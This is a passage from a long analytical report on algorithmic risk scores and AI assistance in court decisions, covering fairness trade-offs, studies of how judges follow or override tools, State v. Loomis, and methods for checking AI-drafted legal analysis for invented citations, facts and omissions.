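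Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a court cannot avoid the problem by having judges estimate the risk themselves.

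The best-known dispute about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from one to ten. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida, and reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supports both statements. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so if a high rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, the error rates had to differ. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, but the gap remained at the higher threshold they preferred.

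*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that forcing two groups' error rates to match can hurt both groups. It describes a case in which false positive rates became equal when the scores for black defendants were barely better than random, with an AUC of 0.57.

Existing tools may still be less fair than they could be. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) found in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* that tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, but did notably worse for defendants of colour in three comparisons. The base rates are also doubtful because they usually come from arrests. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the true gap in offending is smaller than the recorded one. A score that matches the arrest data for both groups would then overstate the risk that black defendants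 pose compared with white defendants.

Which kind of fairness matters more depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag leads to jail, the false positive rate deserves a lot of weight, because it measures how often people who would have done nothing wrong are jailed. It deserves less weight if a flag leads only to a text reminder about the court date.

### The case for using the numbers

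Judges make mistakes too, so a tool should be compared with judges deciding alone. The best evidence in favour of tools comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) built a machine-learning model from New York City bail cases and simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

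In the main results, "crime" means failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges setting bail to consider only whether the defendant would come back. The 2017 working-paper version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports an 11.1% fall in rearrests. In national data on felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the team counted both missed court dates and rearrests, the reduction was 18.8%.

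The working paper also found that judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear. Leniency alone does not explain this, because stricter judges did not focus their additional detentions on the riskiest defendants. The second most lenient fifth of judges detained more people than the most lenient fifth, and could have drawn all the additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third came from that group, and the rest were lower-risk.

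The model's AUC was 0.707, which is well within the usual range for pretrial tools. A modest AUC therefore doesn't show that a tool is worse than a judge.

The researchers also tested how well judges used U by training a second model to imitate them from the recorded facts alone. If judges were making good use of what they saw in the courtroom, they should have predicted better than this model, but they did worse. On average, whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern made their predictions worse. This is a good reason to distrust a hunch about whether someone will come back to court, but unrecorded facts still matter when deciding intent, because they are often the main evidence. For example, how the couple used the endearment is strong evidence of what the man meant, even though it may be little help in predicting whether he will turn up for trial.

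One difficulty in comparing judges' decisions with an algorithm's is that researchers can see what released defendants did but not what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the tattoo does predict crime. Researchers who judged the jailed defendants by the young people who were released would then underestimate their risk. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who had similar defendants because cases were assigned almost at random. They also tested the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear if released. More than half of the estimated reduction in crime remained, as did a little under half of the estimated reduction in jailing.

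Judges may also have aims that the model ignores, such as racial equality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could keep the numbers of black and Hispanic people in jail at the judges' level with almost no loss of benefit. The problem is much larger at sentencing, because deterrence, retribution and remorse all count and the data do not measure them. The researchers chose to study bail for this reason, and they say it would be foolish to conclude from predictions of reoffending that an algorithm could improve sentencing.

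Other comparisons are mixed. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm, and got the same result. In three other datasets the algorithms predicted better than people, especially when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such feedback, but they see police reports, victim statements and the defendant in person, while participants in these experiments read a short list of relevant facts. In a field study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the PSA made more errors than judges and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail.

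The simulation also assumes that judges always follow the model, which they do not. It used a model built for the study, whereas most courts use simpler tools. This evidence gives a court that wants better bail decisions good reason to test a modern model on its own cases, but not to assume that its existing tool would produce the same gains.

### *State v. Loomis* and its warnings

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced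 him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis gave three reasons why the score had denied him due process. The company treated its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how it had weighed his answers. The score described groups of offenders instead of him, and it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record, and that a score used alongside other factors gives the judge more information about the individual. It also reasoned that taking sex into account makes the prediction more accurate because men and women reoffend at different rates.

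The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court called risk assessment "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, partly because blame depends on what the person has already done.

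Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- The company has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and produces its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
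- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Its users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The second warning matters most for someone with an unusual history. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. A group estimate is a reasonable starting point when the judge knows nothing else about a person, but by sentencing she usually knows much more. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

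*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* notes that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. Canada's Supreme Court was stricter about validation in *Ewert v. Canada*, a 2018 case about Indigenous prisoners.

The Wisconsin warnings are accurate, but a judge would find them hard to apply. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still has to guess by how much. The local reoffending rate at each score, broken down by group, would be more informative. The limits are also difficult to enforce, because an appeal court cannot check whether a judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The sentencing judge had named the risk assessment as one of his reasons for refusing probation, but said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without it.

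The main factual dispute in the case was whether Loomis had been involved in the shooting. The judge concluded that he had, because his explanation did not fit the facts, and treated this as a serious aggravating factor. COMPAS could not help settle a question about past conduct, but a chart showing a high risk of violence could easily make a denial seem less believable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not require judges to settle disputed facts before they look at the score, which could have reduced this risk.

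## How AI advice changes the adjudicator's own judgement

An adjudicator who checks an AI system's output may accept it when it is wrong, which is automation bias, or override it when it is right. Oversight rules mostly guard against automation bias by giving her the power to override, but that power helps only if she uses it when the output is wrong.

Most of the evidence on both failures comes from studies of risk scores, because researchers can compare a bail decision with what the defendant did afterwards. They have no later event against which to check a finding about what a man meant by a message.

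### Two trials with real judges

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings, which began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. Court staff scored every case with the PSA, a nine-factor pretrial tool. The judge received a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation for or against cash bail only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, one for each person arrested.

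The judge could make two mistakes. One was to release someone on a signed promise who then missed court or committed a crime. The other was to set cash bail for someone who would have kept the promise, and nobody can observe that directly. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around the problem. The case numbers split defendants more or less at random, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signed promise. Within each group:

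needless cash bail = everyone who would have behaved well − those released on a promise who did behave well

The first quantity on the right is the same for both groups, so if the second is lower in one group, needless cash bail is higher in that group by the same amount. The researchers can therefore tell whether the printout changed the number of people who needlessly faced cash bail, although they cannot tell what that number was.

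The AI printouts hardly changed how often defendants were released and then missed court, or how often they were given cash bail needlessly. Imai and colleagues reported that 23.1% of defendants in the group without printouts were released on a promise and then missed court, compared with 23.3% in the group with them. The share who were released and did come to court was 51.6% without printouts and 51.1% with them, so needless cash bail was about half a percentage point higher with printouts, a difference that could easily be chance. Using slightly newer data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either mistake, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. These are interim results from a single county.

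Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges in the trial followed the PSA 70% of the time, which overstates its influence. According to the table in Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The printout therefore added agreement in about one case in eighteen, and the share of defendants who got cash bail stayed at about a quarter. A court that records only how often its judges agree with a tool will overestimate how much they rely on it, because they would often have made the same decision without it.

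Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that always following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. The judge therefore avoided some needless cash bail by resisting the recommendations, even though seeing them did not detectably improve the decisions.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial, in four Utah counties, where judges decided from the papers without a hearing. The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA, whereas the Wisconsin judge had been more lenient. Without the printout, they set cash bail in 52.7% of cases although the PSA favoured release. The printout reduced this only to 46.1%. Whether their decisions improved depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does, and the case for the printout is stronger if the harm is large. The researchers also point out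 that a risk score estimates only what a person would do if released without bail. It does not estimate whether bail would change that, so a judge can reasonably override an accurate prediction.

### Bad overrides and good ones

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Those who narrowly got the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges were clearly influenced by the recommendations, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative. The researchers found no robust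 evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges often overrode the tool to spare young defendants with high scores. As a prediction this was a mistake, because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame. According to the researchers' simulations, full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, while the actual rise was four points. An override can therefore reflect a value that the tool leaves out, and counting overrides will not distinguish these cases from errors.

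The racial pattern is much harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the 2024 version of the study, departures from the recommendations went along with longer sentences for black defendants. In the 2019 version, there was no evidence that racial gaps grew across the state, but they did grow in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores. Even when a tool ignores race, race still affects the decision if judges grant exceptions unequally.

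The best evidence on who overrides well comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

To avoid counting leniency as error, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest algorithmic scores had been released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety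 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the others and had similar politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people.

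This gives some narrow support to the idea that a person adds something to a machine. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, so the good ones were reading the paperwork better, and their success is little evidence of skill at reading faces. When the question is intent, as in the invented case of the three messages, a court has no later outcome that would show which of its judges decide well.

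### Advice that suits what the judge already thinks

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022). Participants in one of their Dutch experiments were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory benefit checks had just made them more cautious. The racial pattern in Virginia is consistent with selective adherence but does not prove it, because the judges may have known other things about the defendants.

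An adjudicator who already thinks the man in the invented case is dangerous will probably accept the label "death threat" without checking it. If the summary had called the third message a term of endearment, she might have asked for an interpreter. In both cases she would feel she had used her own judgement. Her mistake is demanding more proof of one answer than of the other.

Selective adherence is harder to detect than automation bias because the override rate can make a judge look independent. For example, a judge might accept every "high risk" label for defendants from one neighbourhood and override half of them for defendants from another. If both groups receive the same number of these labels, she overrides a quarter of them overall.

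### Drafts are different from scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and that this should ease fears of automation bias. This seems fair for the average effect of risk scores on judges. Judges often override the scores, the Wisconsin trial found no significant change in errors, and Virginia's judges lost interest in the scores over time.

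Even with scores, a recommendation can still sway judges when a case is close. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation risks less blame if the defendant then does something terrible. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Both findings show that judges respond to the recommendation itself as well as to the facts behind it, but neither shows that the decisions got worse.

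The reassuring conclusion also covers only risk scores, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left drafting tools out of their review. A judge who receives a score of five out of six still has to find her own reasons for jailing someone. A language model's draft comes with reasons and with facts already selected to support them. In the invented case, a draft might describe the three messages as a steady escalation, quote "I will bury you" as the climax, and explain why the sender must have known how frightening it was. Each step would follow from the one before, and nothing in the draft would prompt the adjudicator to notice that the quotation is a machine translation, which she would have to do to reject the draft.

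In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that fluent, human-sounding legal text encourages professionals to defer to it. Her example is an opinion that a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew in July 2025 because it contained invented quotations. Such cases show that errors can get past a court, but not how often.

Experiments would settle more, but there seems to be little experimental evidence on how reading a language model's draft affects a judge. The trials and field studies described above tested only scores. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study conducted with the Los Angeles Superior Court, comes closer, but defendants in default judgments never responded, so these cases rarely involve a dispute over what someone meant. Until someone repeats the Wisconsin design with drafts in place of scores, a court has no good reason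 to assume that its judges will resist a draft as readily as they resist a score.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He says they assume people can oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't, so the rules make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can buy software that it could not defend letting decide alone, point to the official who has the final say, and blame her when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before they adopt it.

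A 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen fits Green's argument. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people who saw an algorithm's predictions became more accurate but still did worse than the algorithm alone. *State v. Loomis* also fits, since the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a secret formula in sentencing partly because a judge would weigh it with other factors.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act, which makes providers responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. The causes of that bias include the overseer's motivation and the way her workplace is organised, which the provider does not control. Awareness may also do little for a judge who has too little time for each case. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would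 at least give courts more specific guidance.

Green's critics have several replies. People sometimes decide better than an algorithm. The Wisconsin judge set less needless bail than the PSA would have, and a tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study beat the algorithm. Accuracy is also only part of an adjudicator's job. She hears the parties, gives reasons they can challenge on appeal, and can weigh factors such as youth that a prediction leaves out. Even a thorough review of an AI tool before purchase will not catch a term of endearment whose meaning is reversed in one file, so someone still has to check the individual case.

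These replies justify keeping the judge but do less to justify the tool. If a judge with the printout does no better than a judge without it, the court has paid for something it doesn't need. Green's proposal therefore seems right as a condition for buying AI, but not as a replacement for checking its output. A court that wants a summarising tool should first test whether its own judges catch the tool's errors.

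### Who should go first

A court can also change the sequence in which the adjudicator and the system do their work. The studies of real judges described above did not compare different sequences, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Forming her own view before seeing the AI's advice protects the adjudicator against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one meets. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list anchoring among the biases that experiments have found in judges and jurors. She can also compare her provisional view with her final one to see what the AI changed. This takes time, but where judges must read the documents anyway, as in England, the extra work is mostly writing a short note.

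The drawback of deciding before seeing the AI's advice is that people defend a view once they have formed it. Confirmation bias also leads them to favour evidence for what they already believe. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. An adjudicator who decides first may therefore reject good advice as well as bad.

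Reading the AI output first is the quickest way for the adjudicator to get to know a large file, and it may turn up a document she would have missed. It suits questions she can settle by checking the source, such as who sent which message and when. It is risky for questions of intent, because she then reads everything else, including the two angry messages, in light of the summary.

A more demanding method is to use AI only to attack a provisional view. The adjudicator writes down what she thinks and why, then asks the system for the best case against it, with the passages in the file that support that case. She cannot treat the answer as confirmation, and she can check each passage. But a language model can produce plausible objections to a sound view as easily as to a bad one, so the fact that it produces them is not evidence that her view is wrong. An unsure judge might be argued out of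 the right answer. If the system raises a point that neither side has made, fairness requires her to put it to the parties before relying on it. Quebec's guidelines advise judges against this kind of use.

For questions of intent and meaning, the adjudicator should probably form a view first and then have the AI system argue against it. The invented case shows a limit of this approach. Suppose she reads the three messages in English, concludes that the third is a death threat, and then opens the AI summary, which agrees. The two opinions are not independent, because both rely on the same machine translation. Forming her view first can't correct an error in that translation, so an interpreter should check the Arabic before she forms any view.

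If nobody has done that, asking the system for arguments against her view might still expose the mistake, provided she gives it the original Arabic. A current model may well recognise the idiom, and she can then raise it with an interpreter and the lawyers. She should also ask for arguments against the corrected reading, since the man may have meant the endearment sarcastically.

### Signs that the check has stopped working

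An override rate near zero is the most obvious warning that a judge is relying too heavily on the tool. It could also mean that the tool is excellent, so the court has to compare the override rate with the tool's known error rate. Suppose a careful audit finds a serious mistake in one summary out of twenty. A judge who has used 400 summaries and corrected none has probably missed about twenty serious mistakes.

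In Angelova and colleagues' study, successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a higher override rate does not prove good judgement. A court learns more from which outputs a judge overrides and why. Warning signs include overrides that nearly always favour the same side or the same group, and reasons that mention no fact the tool lacked. When a judge reviews AI drafts, another warning sign is correcting the style but never the account of a disputed fact.

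Laux and Ruschemeier warn that automation bias is difficult to prove, partly because there is often no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. This is especially true of intent, so a court will usually have to look for patterns across many cases. In a single case, the most useful evidence is how the adjudicator's reasons changed. After the interpreter corrects the third message, the adjudicator may still find that the two angry messages were threats. But if she still writes that the man's messages built up to a threat to kill, she is relying on a threat he never made.

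## Checking AI analysis for errors of fact and law

An adjudicator can settle many errors in AI output by looking at something outside it, such as a published decision, a statute or a page of the case file. These errors are easier to prove than a mistaken view of what somebody meant, but courts still miss them. She can check for them by asking five questions in order:

1. Does each cited authority exist?
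2. Does it support the point for which the AI system cites it?
3. Is it still the law?
4. Does each stated fact appear in the record, meaning the evidence and filings that the court may consider?
5. What did the system leave out?

Reviewers can save work by confirming that a case exists before checking whether it is still good law. If the file contains translations, an interpreter should compare them with the originals first.

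### Checking the authorities

To confirm that a case exists, the adjudicator opens the decision in an established legal database and compares the parties, court and date with the citation. Finding a case at the cited volume and page is not enough, because it may be a different case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief written with ChatGPT that relied on an invented decision called *Varghese*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later recounted that the citation led to a different case and that the brief named a real judge as a member of the fictional panel. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such errors, adds that when the court questioned the lawyers, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The adjudicator should therefore get her copy from a source other than the person or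 tool that supplied the citation.

Software that retrieves real sources before it writes is safer than a plain chatbot but still makes mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this type. Newer tools may do better. A judge also cannot count on opposing lawyers to find each other's errors. In one contract dispute that the Mississippi Free Press reported, the lawyers on both sides had filed invented authorities.

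A case cited by AI may be real and still not support the point it is cited for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.’s Office, Over “Vehement” Dissent* (2026) reproduces much of *Payne v. State*, in which a woman serving a life sentence for murder had asked for a new trial. The trial court refused in an order largely written by a prosecutor, who had not verified its AI-generated citations. Some of the cases did not exist, and others were real but did not support what the order claimed. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the order, suspended the prosecutor from practising before it, and urged trial judges to review proposed orders on the assumption that AI may have helped to write them.

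The adjudicator therefore has to find the quoted passage and check what part it plays in the court's decision. A draft in the invented case of the three messages might quote *Counterman v. Colorado* accurately to support the reasonable-person test for threats. But if the quotation comes from Justice Barrett's dissent, it describes a rule that the majority rejected. For a quotation from a statute, a word search of the official text is usually enough.

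The adjudicator must also check whether an authority is still the law. A language model could correctly summarise the Colorado appeals ruling that upheld the conviction in *Counterman*, but the U.S. Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023. A citator, a database of later rulings that affect a case, would show this. Statutes change too, and a model trained before the Digital Omnibus would probably give August 2026 as the start of the EU's oversight duties for courts, although the date is now December 2027. In a criminal case, she also needs the version of the law that was in force when the defendant acted.

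### Checking the facts

AI systems invent evidence as well as case law. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* describes a New Mexico murder appeal in which the defence lawyer's brief included witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. Searching a legal database won't catch this kind of error, so the adjudicator has to match each factual statement to a page of the record and compare who did what, and when. She should also note whether the page is evidence or only an allegation, because a summary can easily turn "the complaint alleges that he followed her" into "he followed her".

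In the invented case, according to the AI summary, the man wrote "I will bury you", and the summary links to a page of the file. The adjudicator opens the page and finds those words. But the page contains only a machine translation, and the man made no death threat. If she stops there, she will miss the error, because she has checked the summary against the translation and not against what he wrote.

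She has to go back to the earliest form of the evidence in the record, which here is the Arabic message. She gives it to an interpreter who knows Levantine Arabic, along with the messages before and after it, but without the English text or the summary, so that neither can influence the translation. The interpreter's version is "may you bury me", which reverses the meaning, because the speaker is now the one who dies. For other evidence, she should likewise prefer a recording to its transcript and a photograph to a description of it.

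### Finding what the summary left out

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. An adjudicator can look up the name of an invented case, but when a summary leaves something out, every sentence she checks may still be true. Links to the file don't help much, because they lead only to pages that the system used.

Many tools search the file first and pass only the most relevant pages to the language model. The tool in the Los Angeles study described below retrieved either four or ten pages for each question, from files that averaged about 55. Its designers rarely saw it miss a relevant page in their development cases, but they were asking for specific items, such as the date of a payment. Searching for anything that might change the meaning of a message is much harder because, for example, a couple's old affectionate texts do not look like evidence about a threat.

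The obvious remedy is to read some pages at random. Suppose a file has N pages, the summary has left out something important on k of them, and the adjudicator reads n pages chosen at random. Then, approximately:

chance of missing all of them = (1 − n/N)^k

If a reviewer reads 30 randomly chosen pages of a 300-page file, and the summary omits something important from 30 of the 300 pages, she has about a 4% chance of missing all of them. If the summary omits something important from just one page, she has a 90% chance of missing it. Random sampling is therefore a good way to detect a generally poor summary, but it will probably miss a single document that would change the outcome.

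She needs to choose most of her reading deliberately. She can start by listing every document in the file and marking those the summary cites. She can then read the short uncited documents in full and random pages from the long ones. Regardless of what the summary cites, she should read the full statements of the people whose conduct or understanding is in dispute, and the text before and after every important quotation. She should also look for the documents each party relies on most, since a party has a strong reason to point to evidence that helps its case.

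Suppose the file in the invented case includes 4,000 messages from the man's phone, and the summary cites three. If he had used the endearment in 20 earlier messages, a random sample of 40 messages would miss all of them about 82% of the time. A word search would find most of them in seconds if it covered the different spellings in Arabic and Latin letters. The adjudicator or the interpreter could then read the conversations around them.

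Sometimes the record itself is incomplete. If the prosecution filed only the three messages, no check of the summary will reveal the others, and the adjudicator would have to ask the parties whether the rest of the conversation exists. A second AI system can also suggest possible omissions from the summary, and each suggestion is easy to check against the file. But if it finds none, that doesn't prove the summary is complete, because it may have missed the same pages.

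### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. His order contained nearly every kind of error described above. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors the Fifth Circuit later found. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the case. It cited declarations by four people who are not in the record and may not exist. It also attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, including "critical race theory", and stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes.

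The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days after the order, and Wingate replaced it. The corrected order dropped the invented facts but still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals decision. FindLaw reports that lawyers in the case searched legal databases and could not find it. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month. Even so, Wingate incorporated the corrected order into a longer-lasting injunction in August. According to a passage of the ruling quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the invented case came to light in the appeals court only at oral argument.

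Wingate's chambers seem to have removed the errors that others had pointed out without checking everything else. An adjudicator who finds one hallucination in a draft should treat every other authority and fact in it as unchecked.

ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reported that Wingate at first declined to explain the errors. He explained them in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to him. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, to synthesise public information on the docket, the court's list of filings in the case. The court then issued an early draft that had not been through the usual review. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". The summary seems to have produced parties who did not exist,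 although guidance for judges often treats summarising as safer than legal analysis.

Wingate also described two new checks. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would probably have exposed *Cousins*, because staff would not have found it. It would not have caught the invented plaintiffs or the false quotations from the statute, which the second clerk could find only by comparing the draft with the record and the text of the law.

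On 22 October 2026 the appeals court vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. The hallucinations were part of the reason, but the majority also held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The third judge on the panel, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the order. The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The Los Angeles Times article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reported that the blocked sections would take effect once the time to seek a rehearing ran out or the court refused one. The law's challengers stood to lose their protection even though the invented material came from Wingate's court.

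The court's reasons for reassigning the case to a new judge also apply to cases without AI. In the passages that The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes, the majority noted that Wingate had deleted the false facts without explaining why his order should stand without them. It thought an embarrassed judge might be tempted to show that his first view had been right. It also thought that sending the case back to him would damage public respect for the courts, and that the benefit of a new judge outweighed the disadvantages.

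An adjudicator who finds a false fact in her own draft faces the same temptation. After deleting the sentence, she still has to work out whether her conclusion follows and write down why. In the invented case, this means deciding again whether the two angry messages were threats, without relying on "I will bury you".

### How often this happens

Similar errors have appeared in other rulings. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge drafted an order citing two cases that do not exist, and that he told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research. Quebec has had at least two such decisions: the arbitrator's award that the Superior Court annulled, and the judgment that La Presse reported on in March 2026.

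Damien Charlotin's database is the best-known count of AI hallucinations in legal cases, though it mostly covers the parties' filings. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, a rise of nearly three a day. The database had 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026 and, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total therefore grew by about five a day both from December to May and from May to October. The problem may have levelled off, or cases may already be entering the database as fast as they can be recorded.

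The Washington Times (2025) reported in August that only four of the nearly 250 entries involved mistakes in judges' own rulings. This is weak evidence that judges are more careful than lawyers, because the opponent and the judge both have reason to check a lawyer's brief, while often only the losing side has reason to check a judgment.

A separate Canadian count, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), reports 284 decisions that had noted problematic AI use by 4 November 2026, 37 of them in Quebec. In 230 of the 284, someone had cited decisions that do not exist. The other 54 involved other problems, so confirming that a case exists will not catch every error. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, observed in August that people without lawyers were filing better-written documents with more fictitious references, which the courts now have to verify one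 by one. The quality of the writing is therefore a poor indication of whether anyone checked the sources.

### A test of AI-assisted checking in Los Angeles

AI can also help with the checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a July 2026 study by Stanford researchers working with the Los Angeles Superior Court, tested this on cases brought by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. The defendants had not responded, so only the court could catch a faulty claim before entering judgment.

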